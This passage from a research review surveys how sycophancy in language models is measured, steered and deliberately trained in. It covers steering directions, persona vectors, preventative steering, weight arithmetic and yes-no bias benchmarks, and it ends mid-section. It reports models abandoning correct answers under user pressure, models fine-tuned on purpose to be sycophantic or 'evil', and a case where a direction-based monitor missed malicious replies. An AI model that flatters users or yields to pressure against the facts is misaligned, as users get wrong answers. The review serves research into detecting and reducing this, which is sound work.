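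To steer the model, Bohacek and colleagues set the selected sycophantic features to zero and measured how often replies validated the user, avoided directness or accepted the user's framing. The average score was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, and 0.33 for the best system prompt. The average covers only 50 scenarios, and the ten versions of the method scored between 0.33 and 0.48, so part of its lead over persona vectors may come from picking the best version. The score also doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct.

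Quite different directions can have similar effects. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered models with directions for the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had built without data about sycophancy. These directions reduced the models' preference for the user's opinion on philosophical questions. The reduction was 68 per cent as large as that from a purpose-built direction in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 per cent as large in Qwen 3 32B. The role directions were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, so successful steering with a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

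In Qwen, random directions of the same length also reduced sycophancy on average, and the role directions reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that average. With the sceptic or judge direction, Qwen still gave the correct fact in response to all 16 true and false claims tested. This makes it less likely that Qwen was disagreeing indiscriminately, but 16 claims are too few to rule out smaller losses in accuracy.

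A direction can also work at one strength and fail at another. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, found that increasing the strength of contrastive activation addition did not reliably reduce sycophancy. Across three models and three datasets, the average rank correlation between strength and effect was −0.12. Their alternative finds the 100 or 150 main directions in which sycophantic and honest prompts differ, then multiplies the activation's component in the space they span by β² and the rest by β. Its average correlation was 0.92. However, scaling doesn't push the activation towards either the sycophantic or the honest side, and the researchers don't claim to know why it works.

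### A protocol for testing a direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked whether the residual stream shows that a model is about to give way before it starts its second answer. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions, using four kinds of pushback: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal and a claim that everyone disagrees. Their protocol has seven steps:

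1. Keep the questions that the model first answers correctly, and have another model judge its final answer after each pushback. Simple text matching would count "it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct when the answer is Mars.
2. Record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the second answer begins.
3. For each question on which the model sometimes gave way and sometimes didn't, subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first. Average these differences over the questions.
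4. Leave out one question at a time, with all its conversations, and test the direction built from the other questions on it.
5. Shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
6. Run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, namely whether the prompt contains pushback at all.
7. Accept the direction only if its AUROC on left-out questions is at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. Only then test its causal effect, on a separate half of the questions.

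The fourth step matters because conversations about the same question are nearly identical, and because a space with 1,536 dimensions offers many ways to separate a few examples. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to build it and 0.53 on left-out questions. In the full experiment, the best layer scored 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, both far below 0.70. The thresholds from shuffled labels were 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama. Only Qwen's score exceeded its threshold, and choosing the best of 28 layers could explain the margin. The pushback control scored 1.000 in both models.

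That control shows that the procedure works, but it is an easy test because the two kinds of prompt contain visibly different text. A control using a property that is harder to detect would show how weak a signal the procedure could find with this amount of data.

Several earlier results appear to exceed 0.70. The directions of Vennemeyer and colleagues reached an AUROC above 0.97, and the probes of Baez and colleagues scored at least 0.91 on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. But both use activations from after the model's reply, when the text already shows whether it agreed. To pass this protocol, they would have to predict the outcome before the reply begins, on questions not used to build the direction. The high accuracies Genadi and colleagues report need the same check.

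Gupta and colleagues' directions for cue-induced errors scored between 0.70 and 0.81 in tuned models. They would pass the protocol if those scores held up on left-out questions and against shuffled labels. Passing wouldn't show that a direction represents deference, because models tend to abandon answers they were unsure about. The protocol should therefore also require a direction to predict more than the model's initial confidence does.

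Failing the protocol doesn't rule out steering either. A direction can affect the answer even if it never varies between the original prompts, like the third coordinate in the earlier example. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy by steering with role directions that came from unrelated data. Aamir and Bin Adil treat readability as a prerequisite for steering, but they didn't steer their models, and they leave open whether larger models or individual attention heads would give a different result.

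### When less sycophancy doesn't improve accuracy

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 settings it tested, for example from 57.0 to 25.3 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Such a result is incomplete without the rate at which the model corrects its own mistakes, because a model that never changed its answer would show no sycophancy of this kind but would also never correct a wrong answer.

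Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and then hears "Are you sure?" after every answer. It abandons 6 of its right answers and corrects 6 of its wrong ones:

| Steering | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 60 |
| Prevents every change | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Prevents only harmful changes | 0 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 66 |

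Both kinds of steering reduce the sycophancy rate from 10 per cent to zero, but only the second increases accuracy. A benchmark that counts only abandoned answers can't distinguish them.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both rates on multiple-choice questions. In the notation above, pushback changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak,

so it helps when the initial accuracy a is below c / (c + k). In the example, k is 0.10 and c is 0.15, which puts the break-even point at exactly 60 per cent.

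The rates depended heavily on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. The short limit was 96 tokens for the Qwen models and 256 for OLMo, and the long limit was 1,024 for all of them:

| Model and questions | Short limit: abandoned, corrected | Short limit: change in accuracy | Long limit: abandoned, corrected | Long limit: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 8.4%, 12.3% | −1.3 points | 13.6%, 43.2% | +5.7 points |
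| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13.0%, 21.8% | −2.6 points | 12.6%, 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 3.6%, 21.3% | −0.1 points | 3.6%, 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 16.9%, 27.3% | +1.2 points | 19.7%, 33.7% | +2.2 points |

With the long limit, Qwen3-4B lost about 9 right answers per 100 MMLU questions and gained about 15. Steering that prevented every change would therefore have left its accuracy nearly 6 points lower. But on open-ended questions, which offer no short list of alternatives, Aamir and Bin Adil's two small models abandoned 42 and 43 per cent of their right answers and corrected only 13 and 14 per cent of their wrong ones.

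Lee built a steering direction from the activations just after the pushback, subtracting the average for right answers the model abandoned from the average for those it kept. In most steering tests, Lee had the model answer immediately to save computation. In Qwen3-4B, steering with this direction cut abandoned right answers from 6.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and accuracy stayed the same.

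Lee then tried two variations. One removed the component shared with the corresponding direction for wrong answers, and the other added a direction meant to encourage changes to wrong answers. The original method and both variations moved the two rates along the same frontier, so none reduced abandoned answers without also reducing corrections. Random directions had no systematic effect in this model.

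The learned direction did little in the other models. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced abandoned answers from 4.8 to 3.2 per cent at best, while random directions shifted both rates together. OLMo never changed its answer when it answered immediately, so Lee let it write replies of up to 256 tokens while steering it. The learned direction and a random one showed no difference.

These results may not apply to longer replies. Lee trained a probe to distinguish wrong answers that a model corrected from wrong answers that it kept, then tested whether the probe also predicted which right answers the model would abandon. It did with the short limit, even after accounting for the model's confidence, but added nothing with the long limit. A single tendency to change the answer may therefore explain both the corrections and the abandoned right answers when the model has little room to reason, but not when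 it has more. Steering might be more selective with the long limit, but Lee didn't test this.

Genadi and colleagues' results also suggest that the trade-off isn't universal. With steering, Llama abandoned half as many right answers and still corrected almost as many wrong ones. Their study used free-form answers and steered selected heads, while Lee steered the whole residual stream at one layer. Testing both methods on the same questions would show which difference matters.

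### Steering only when the model seems right

If a direction makes a model keep its answers whether or not they are right, one solution is to apply it only when the first answer is right. This is called gated steering, and it needs a classifier, the gate, to estimate whether the answer is correct. Lee's gates had an AUROC of 0.81. Steering with them improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B, even though some versions also reversed the direction when the gate didn't predict a right answer. A perfect gate would have improved accuracy by 6.9 and 1.5 points, respectively.

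A gate with an AUROC of 0.81 may still work poorly on the answers that pushback can change. Lee found that models were more likely to abandon right answers when they were less confident in them, and a gate is probably most likely to mistake those answers for wrong ones. In the example with 100 questions, a gate that protected only two of the six right answers at risk and blocked one of the six corrections would have a net gain of one answer out of a possible six.

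Gating matters most when mistakes are rare. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) told MedGemma-27B that most of its colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. The hint changed the model's answer from right to wrong on 135 of 1,273 medical exam questions. Subtracting the average shift in activations at layer 29 repaired 21.9 per cent of these errors, or about 30 answers, but the model kept only 91.2 per cent of its correct answers on prompts without the hint. If the same rate of loss applied to the whole exam, steering every prompt would break more answers than it repaired for any model that answered more than about 340 questions correctly.

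Grouping the prompts by the direction of their shift and using a separate vector for each group raised the repair rate to 29.2 per cent. Removing individual sparse-autoencoder features repaired nothing. The researchers calculated the single average vector from the same 135 cases they tested it on, so its repair rate on new questions could be lower.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) explicitly requires that normal turns stay unchanged, and its method steers only when it detects a problem. It is easier to detect that a user is applying pressure than that the model's answer is right, but detecting pressure isn't enough to decide when to steer, because a user who pushes back may be correct.

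### Separating pressure from evidence

Lee's pushback gave no reason to change the answer, so any correction had to come from the model's own second look. When users also provide evidence, an intervention should preserve the model's response to the evidence and weaken its response to the pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines a direction for each:

v_yielding = mean of (h with pressure − h without feedback)

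v_updating = mean of (h with evidence − h without feedback).

The angle between the yielding direction and the average shift caused by evidence determines how much an edit to one affects the other. If their cosine is 0.6, removing the yielding direction from the activations shortens the average shift by 20 per cent, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If their cosine is 0.9, the shift loses more than half its length. How much this affects the answer depends on the later layers.

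*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tries to avoid this overlap by editing attention to the prompt instead of adding or removing a fixed direction. It uses the model's own judgements to identify which tokens express pressure and which supply information, then reduces the influence of the pressure tokens and increases that of the information tokens. Its benchmark, CoPE-Bench, puts pressure for one answer and evidence for another in the same prompt, so it can distinguish models that follow the evidence from those that give in to the user or stubbornly keep their original answer.

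## Training a bias in on purpose and tracking the change

Researchers who steer an ordinary assistant away from sycophancy don't know exactly what its training added or which examples were responsible. They can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model to have the bias and comparing its activations or weights before and after. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same questions with unbiased answers shows which changes come only from the subject and format of the questions. This is the most direct form of the comparison test because the researchers know the starting model, the data and the intended change.

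A planted bias can still be hard to recognise. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested this with three pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, fine-tuned on the same questions. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to give whatever answer the prompt suggested. Claude, an AI model, then had to identify the sycophantic one from the weights alone. The size of the weight differences did not help. A better clue was that some late attention heads copied answer labels more strongly in one model. But an honest model also has to output a label, so this clue was not conclusive, and Claude's stated confidence stayed between 70 and 75 per cent.

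### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used directions for character traits, including sycophancy, to track and control what a model learns in fine-tuning. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to extract one:

1. Prompt a language model to answer a set of questions sycophantically, and then to answer them in the opposite way.
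2. Have a second model judge the replies, and keep only those that show the intended behaviour.
3. Run the model under study on both sets and average its residual stream over all the tokens of the replies, separately for each layer.
4. Subtract the average for the opposite replies from the average for the sycophantic ones.

The result is a difference-of-means direction, v. Because it averages over whole replies, it can include both a flattering tone and a readiness to accept false claims, two things Vennemeyer and colleagues found to be separate. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a trait's vector changes when a prompt gives the model a different persona, so a vector taken from the default assistant may work less well with other personas.

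To track a trait, researchers measure how far fine-tuning moves the average activation along v. Grant and colleagues did this for an "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on malicious replies with and without two defences. One was preventative steering, which adds v to the activations during training. The other was inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour. They removed both before testing the model:

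| Training on malicious replies | Shift along v | Trait score afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −7.0 | 33.3 |

The first two rows suggest that a larger shift goes with a stronger trait. The third row breaks this pattern because the model moved away from "evil" along v but still gave many malicious replies. A monitor that tracked only this direction would have missed them.

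Behaviour can also change while the activations shift in nearly the same direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful example leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Larger LoRA matrices made the misalignment more frequent, but the direction of the activation shift barely changed.

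### Why adding the trait can keep it out

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains that preventative steering supplies a constant "dose" of the trait during training, so training changes the weights less toward producing the trait themselves.

Suppose the training replies call for an activation 3 units further along v than the original model produces. Let ε be the amount the researcher adds and w the amount the weights learn to add, starting from zero. A simple loss is

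loss = ½(3 − w − ε)².

Training changes w in proportion to 3 − w − ε, so it stops at w = 3 − ε. The researcher then removes ε, and only w remains:

| Added during training (ε) | Loss at the start | Left in the weights at the end (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | 8 | −4 |

At ε = 3, the model has nothing to learn along v. Larger values of ε overshoot, so training compensates in the opposite direction and leaves the weights with less of the trait than they started with.

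Grant and colleagues found much of this pattern in the real model. Training on malicious replies pushed the activations towards v without steering, and away from v with steering at a strength of 2. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, close to where the push changed direction, and at a strength of 2 it was higher than without steering. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the trait in place, so the defence depends on the vector's direction.

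The simple model predicts that a strength of about 0.75 should be enough, but the real model still scored 63.3 at a strength of 1, so it must have learned part of the trait in other ways. Grant and colleagues tested this by deleting the part of the training signal along v, and the model learned the trait almost as well as before, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. Forcing that part to point away from v cut the score to 0.5. Forcing it to point towards v produced a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, though it also made the replies much less coherent. So the direction can control what the model learns, but the model can also learn the trait without it.

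Sycophancy fits the explanation less well. At the start of training, the sycophantic replies pushed the activations very slightly away from the sycophancy vector, yet the trait score still rose to 94.1. Adding the vector at a strength of 1.5 reduced the final score to 56.2. This protection against planted sycophancy is not specific to the sycophancy vector, because the "evil" vector also reduced the score, to 59.2 at a strength of 5. The sycophancy vector gave little protection against the "evil" trait.

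Under the simple model, subtracting v during training should also strengthen the trait, because the weights have to make up for the subtraction. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* (Samyani and colleagues, 2026) found this effect for sycophancy in a small Gemma model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found it for emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice. Steering away from the misalignment direction during training raised the share of misaligned answers from about 19 to 28 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24 to 50 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering with random directions caused no increase.

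### Steering during training and after it

The alternative is to let the model learn the trait and subtract v whenever the model runs. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared this method with steering during training on a model that they had taught 1,000 new facts. The training raised the model's accuracy on these facts from 6 to 93 per cent but also made it invent more information. Both methods could reduce the amount it invented to the original level. Subtracting v afterwards reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent and substantially lowered the MMLU score, whereas steering during training left accuracy at 79 per cent and the MMLU score intact.

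This test concerned invented facts. Chen and Arditi tested sycophancy using ordinary medical data that doesn't encourage it. Preventative steering lowered the model's existing sycophancy to about zero and barely changed its MMLU score. They didn't measure whether the model still accepted valid corrections, an ability that steering against ordinary sycophancy often damages.

A later test with sycophantic training data was less successful. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models until at least 89 per cent of their replies were sycophantic. At the highest steering strength, 28 per cent of replies were still sycophantic in Llama-3.1-8B, 60 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. They steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain some of the difference. Tang and colleagues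 also tried subtracting the vector after training, but they did so in the original models, which had never learned the trait, so their results can't show which method works better against a planted bias.

MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in these experiments, but the models' responses to harmful requests changed more. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42 to 59 per cent on one benchmark, but results on a second benchmark didn't change and results on a third improved. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

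General knowledge tests also don't measure whether the defence prevented the model from learning something useful from the same data. Grant and colleagues tested this by writing all the malicious replies in capital letters, a harmless habit the model could learn from them. Without a defence, 99 per cent of the trained model's text was in capitals. Preventative steering strong enough to cut the "evil" score from 91.9 to 37.5 also reduced the share of text in capitals to 51 per cent.

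### Subtracting the change from the weights

Researchers can also undo a planted bias in the weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) starts with two fine-tunings of the same model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the resulting weights, the edited model is

θ_new = θ − α(θ₊ − θ₋).

Changes that both fine-tunings make, such as learning the format of the examples, cancel in the subtraction.

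Subtracting the difference between two opposed fine-tunings may have an advantage over activation steering, as the two-number model illustrates. In that model, fine-tuning created a framing bias by changing the readout from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). Suppose the opposed fine-tunings give readouts of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Their difference is (0, 1), and subtracting half of it from the biased readout restores (1, 0). Both prompts then have a logit difference of 1, and the model can still detect that a text mentions a loss, because it uses a different readout for that. With activation steering, ablating the direction destroyed this ability, and adding a fixed vector to every prompt left the bias in place.

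This works because the two questions use separate weights. In a real network, many tasks share weights, so subtracting a weight change can also affect other tasks. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes a more general difference between changing weights and steering activations. A transformer block outputs x + W·F(x), where x is its input. Changing W affects only the second term, whereas steering after the block acts on the sum, so each method can produce changes that the other can't.

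*C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested how selective weight arithmetic is on refusal instead of sycophancy. It compared weight arithmetic across all layers with an edit restricted to a circuit for refusal. When the two edited models refused about the same share of harmful requests, the one with the unrestricted edit almost always refused more harmless requests. This suggests that locating the behaviour first can reduce side effects, at least for refusal.

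An earlier method, pinpoint tuning, applied the same idea to sycophancy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, used activation patching to find the attention heads that most affected whether a model apologised after hearing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They then fine-tuned only those heads, on conversations in which the assistant kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones. The results for Llama-2-13B were:

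| Part trained | Right answers kept after the challenge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| Whole model | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| Whole model with LoRA | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| 64 selected heads | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads | 74.1% | not reported |

Pinpoint tuning avoided the loss in mathematics that came with training the whole model, but so did LoRA, which doesn't select any heads. The ability may therefore have survived because both methods change the model less, rather than because the researchers found the right heads. Training random heads also produced most of the improvement, with overall accuracy after the challenge reaching 45.9 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for the selected heads. Agreement with users' opinions on subjective questions, another kind of sycophancy, fell only from 83.5 to 81.3 per cent after the training.

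More recent studies differ on where to make such an edit. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, traces sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in each of ten out of eleven open models. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. Shrinking the strongest component of this matrix reduced sycophancy on forced-choice questions, and enlarging it had the opposite effect. This is hard to reconcile with the opinion heads in attention layers, or with Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that MLP blocks did not detectably contribute to the effect of social pressure. One possible explanation is that changing a component can shift the answer even if it doesn't normally carry the user's opinion.

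It seems possible to train sycophancy into a model at many different locations. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on sycophantic legal or medical advice, sometimes training only the first three layers and sometimes only the last three. Both versions learned the behaviour and generalised it to other subjects to about the same extent. Successfully training sycophancy in or out at one location therefore doesn't show that the behaviour normally depends on that location.

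### Traces of narrow training

Narrow training may also leave signs that make a planted bias unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models trained on narrow material such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They trained 20 of the models themselves and took the other 13 from earlier studies. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens.

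That difference revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers converted it into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top results were relevant to that subject. Adding it to the activations made the model write text like its training data. For example, a model trained on baking facts brought up cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only talk to the models, even with ten times as many questions.

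Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. Consistent with this, undoing the change along the trace made the three tested models worse at predicting their training data and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left almost no traces.

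None of the 33 models had learned sycophancy, and the traces mostly revealed a subject rather than a way of responding to users. Even so, a model trained only on sycophantic medical advice might differ from its original version mainly by representing medicine all the time. A direction built from that difference would capture little of the sycophancy. A control model trained on honest answers to the same questions would share the medical trace, so comparing the two trained models would largely remove it. Persona vectors also avoid the problem, because they come from the original model and don't depend on the training data.

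### How closely planted sycophancy resembles the ordinary kind

Planted and ordinary sycophancy may use the same representation, since directions for character traits from early in pretraining can still steer finished assistants. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) obtained such directions from OLMo-3-7B by having it continue stories about a character with the trait. They could extract working directions after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't need to create a direction for sycophancy, but it may change which inputs activate it.

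Planted sycophancy also spreads beyond its training data, as an assistant's general habit would. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models gave sycophantic replies on new subjects at roughly the same rate as on the subject they were trained on. If 80 per cent of a model's legal answers were sycophantic, about 80 per cent of its financial answers would be too. This held across five models and many training settings. The two rates matched more closely for sycophancy than for unsafe advice, which spread less when the researchers trained only the last layers.

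Planted biases and those learned from ordinary training data differ most in the data behind them. Every example in a planted dataset can show the bias, whereas ordinary training data contains it in weak and scattered forms. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured how strongly the training examples of three open models activated a sycophancy direction. Instruction data and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three models, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. The highest-scoring datasets often involved invented personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". The direction may therefore partly detect tone, and a high score doesn't prove that an example taught the model to agree with mistakes.

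The experiment by Samyani and colleagues is closer to ordinary training because none of its examples endorsed an error. In every training conversation, the user proposed a correct solution to a mathematics problem and the model confirmed it. The trained model also confirmed wrong solutions. When the researchers built the steering vector from prompts related to the task, preventative steering reduced this sycophancy more than inoculation prompting did, without lowering mathematical accuracy. With a vector built from more general prompts, it did worse than inoculation prompting. This limits its use against ordinary sycophancy, because developers often don't know in advance which task will cause it.

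The training method may also matter. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on computer code with hidden security flaws. With LoRA, 3.4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they updated all the weights. Updating all the weights also moved the instruction-tuned model away from the misalignment direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports almost identical shifts under the two methods, but its data consisted of misinformation and risky financial advice. The type of data probably explains the disagreement, since Drake and Eberstadt also found widespread misalignment after updating all the weights on openly harmful medical advice. To compare planted and ordinary sycophancy more directly, researchers could take the direction that separates a deliberately sycophantic model from its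 honest twin and remove it from an ordinary assistant. If the two kinds of sycophancy share a mechanism, this should reduce the assistant's sycophancy more than removing the direction for an unrelated planted habit.

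## Choice consistency: yes-or-no wording, option order and circular preferences

Researchers who plant a bias in a model know what triggers it. The trigger is harder to identify in yes-or-no questions, where one change of wording can alter several things at once. Suppose one user asks "Should I report my colleague?" and another in the same situation asks "Should I keep quiet?" If the model answers "no" to both, it gives them opposite advice. Such a model lacks choice consistency, which means making the same decision however the question is worded, ordered or labelled.

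### Preferring inaction and answering "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people in three experiments. The first gave 285 people and four models 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The second experiment, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. It found the same omission bias, and most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The third, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from the forum Reddit.

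According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the yes-no bias on the Reddit dilemmas averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing.

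*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a fourth study, which looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat-tuned model, and Centaur, which was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat-tuned version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

Including Centaur makes this comparison more informative than one between a base model and a chat model alone, because Centaur's training, unlike a base model's, should have taught it to treat the prompt as a choice. Its result also suggests that not every kind of fine-tuning data produces these biases. But all three versions belong to one model family, and chance variation between training runs could explain part of the difference. The comparison also can't show which stage of chat tuning mattered. It is moderate evidence that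 chat tuning introduced or amplified the two biases in Llama 3.1, and weak evidence about other models. Cheung and colleagues conclude only that the biases "likely arise" from this kind of tuning.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark for omission bias, but it has no base-model comparison. Each of its 218 scenarios has two versions. In one scenario, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the action version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the omission version, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the question is whether to intervene. Answering "yes" leads to the deer's death in the first version and prevents it in the second, so a consistent model should give opposite answers. Two "no" answers count as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action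 bias.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The larger model in each family showed less omission bias. The rates come from unusually difficult scenarios, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Average omission bias was about 30 per cent on these scenarios and 17 per cent on a random sample of all valid scenarios. Telling the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and made answers more consistent, though some of the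 reduction could come with more action bias.

The benchmark also can't separate omission bias from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100 per cent. Adding questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would separate the two. None of these studies examined activations, so they don't show whether a direction or circuit carries omission bias.

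### Measuring the stance and the bias separately

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) studied the yes-no bias in ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Varying the models' reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, which answered 1.35 million prompts about 20 moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or causes harm for the greater good. In the simplest comparison, Huang asked the model whether it approved of this course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it.

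Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the course when "no" does. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

measures the model's stance, and

b = p₊ − p₋

measures the bias, which is positive for a pull towards "yes" and negative for a pull towards "no".

For example, suppose a model answers "no" to "Do you approve?" 70 per cent of the time and to "Do you oppose?" 80 per cent of the time. A "no" rejects the course under the first wording and endorses it under the second, so p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.8. This gives z = 0.1 and b = −0.5, which means the model slightly favours the course but is strongly biased towards answering "no". A model that endorsed the course 55 per cent of the time under both wordings would have the same z, but its b would be zero.

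These formulas can change the interpretation of earlier results. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they lean towards "no" whether the question asks if they agree or disagree. But Braun compared "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" with rejections of the statement in a neutral question. This is the wrong comparison, because answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the statement. Applying the formula for b to Braun's English counts for the agree and disagree questions gives +0.20 to +0.30 in four models, which means they leaned towards "yes", and −0.02 in GPT-4o. Those four models accepted the statements less often than with the neutral wording, but that wording always listed acceptance first, which may have favoured it.

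A small b doesn't always mean that a model is insensitive to wording. Huang describes the relationship as

p₊ = σ((θ + f) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − f) / s),

where θ is the model's stance from a separate rating task, f is its sensitivity to wording, s is smaller for more decisive models, and σ is the function used for linear probes. With f = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model with a strong stance of 0.8 has a b of only 0.002, because it endorses the course almost every time under either wording. With a weak stance of 0.1, the same model has p₊ = 0.95, p₋ = 0.27 and a b of 0.68. An intervention could therefore reduce b by making the model more decisive, without reducing its sensitivity to wording.

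### Word, position and verdict

Even a correctly calculated b can combine three effects. The model may prefer the word "no", prefer the option in a particular position, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separates these effects in two steps.

The first step varies the printed order of "yes" and "no". If d₁ is the bias with "yes" printed first and d₂ the bias with "no" printed first, then

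position pull = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

word pull = (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

The word pull still includes any preference for a verdict, because "yes" always affirms the question. The second step therefore replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and independently varies the wording of the question, the meaning of each label and the printed order of the options. Averaging over these combinations leaves the pull towards the affirmative verdict, which is approval when the question asks about approval and opposition when it asks about opposition.

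Three models, tested without extended reasoning, gave these results:

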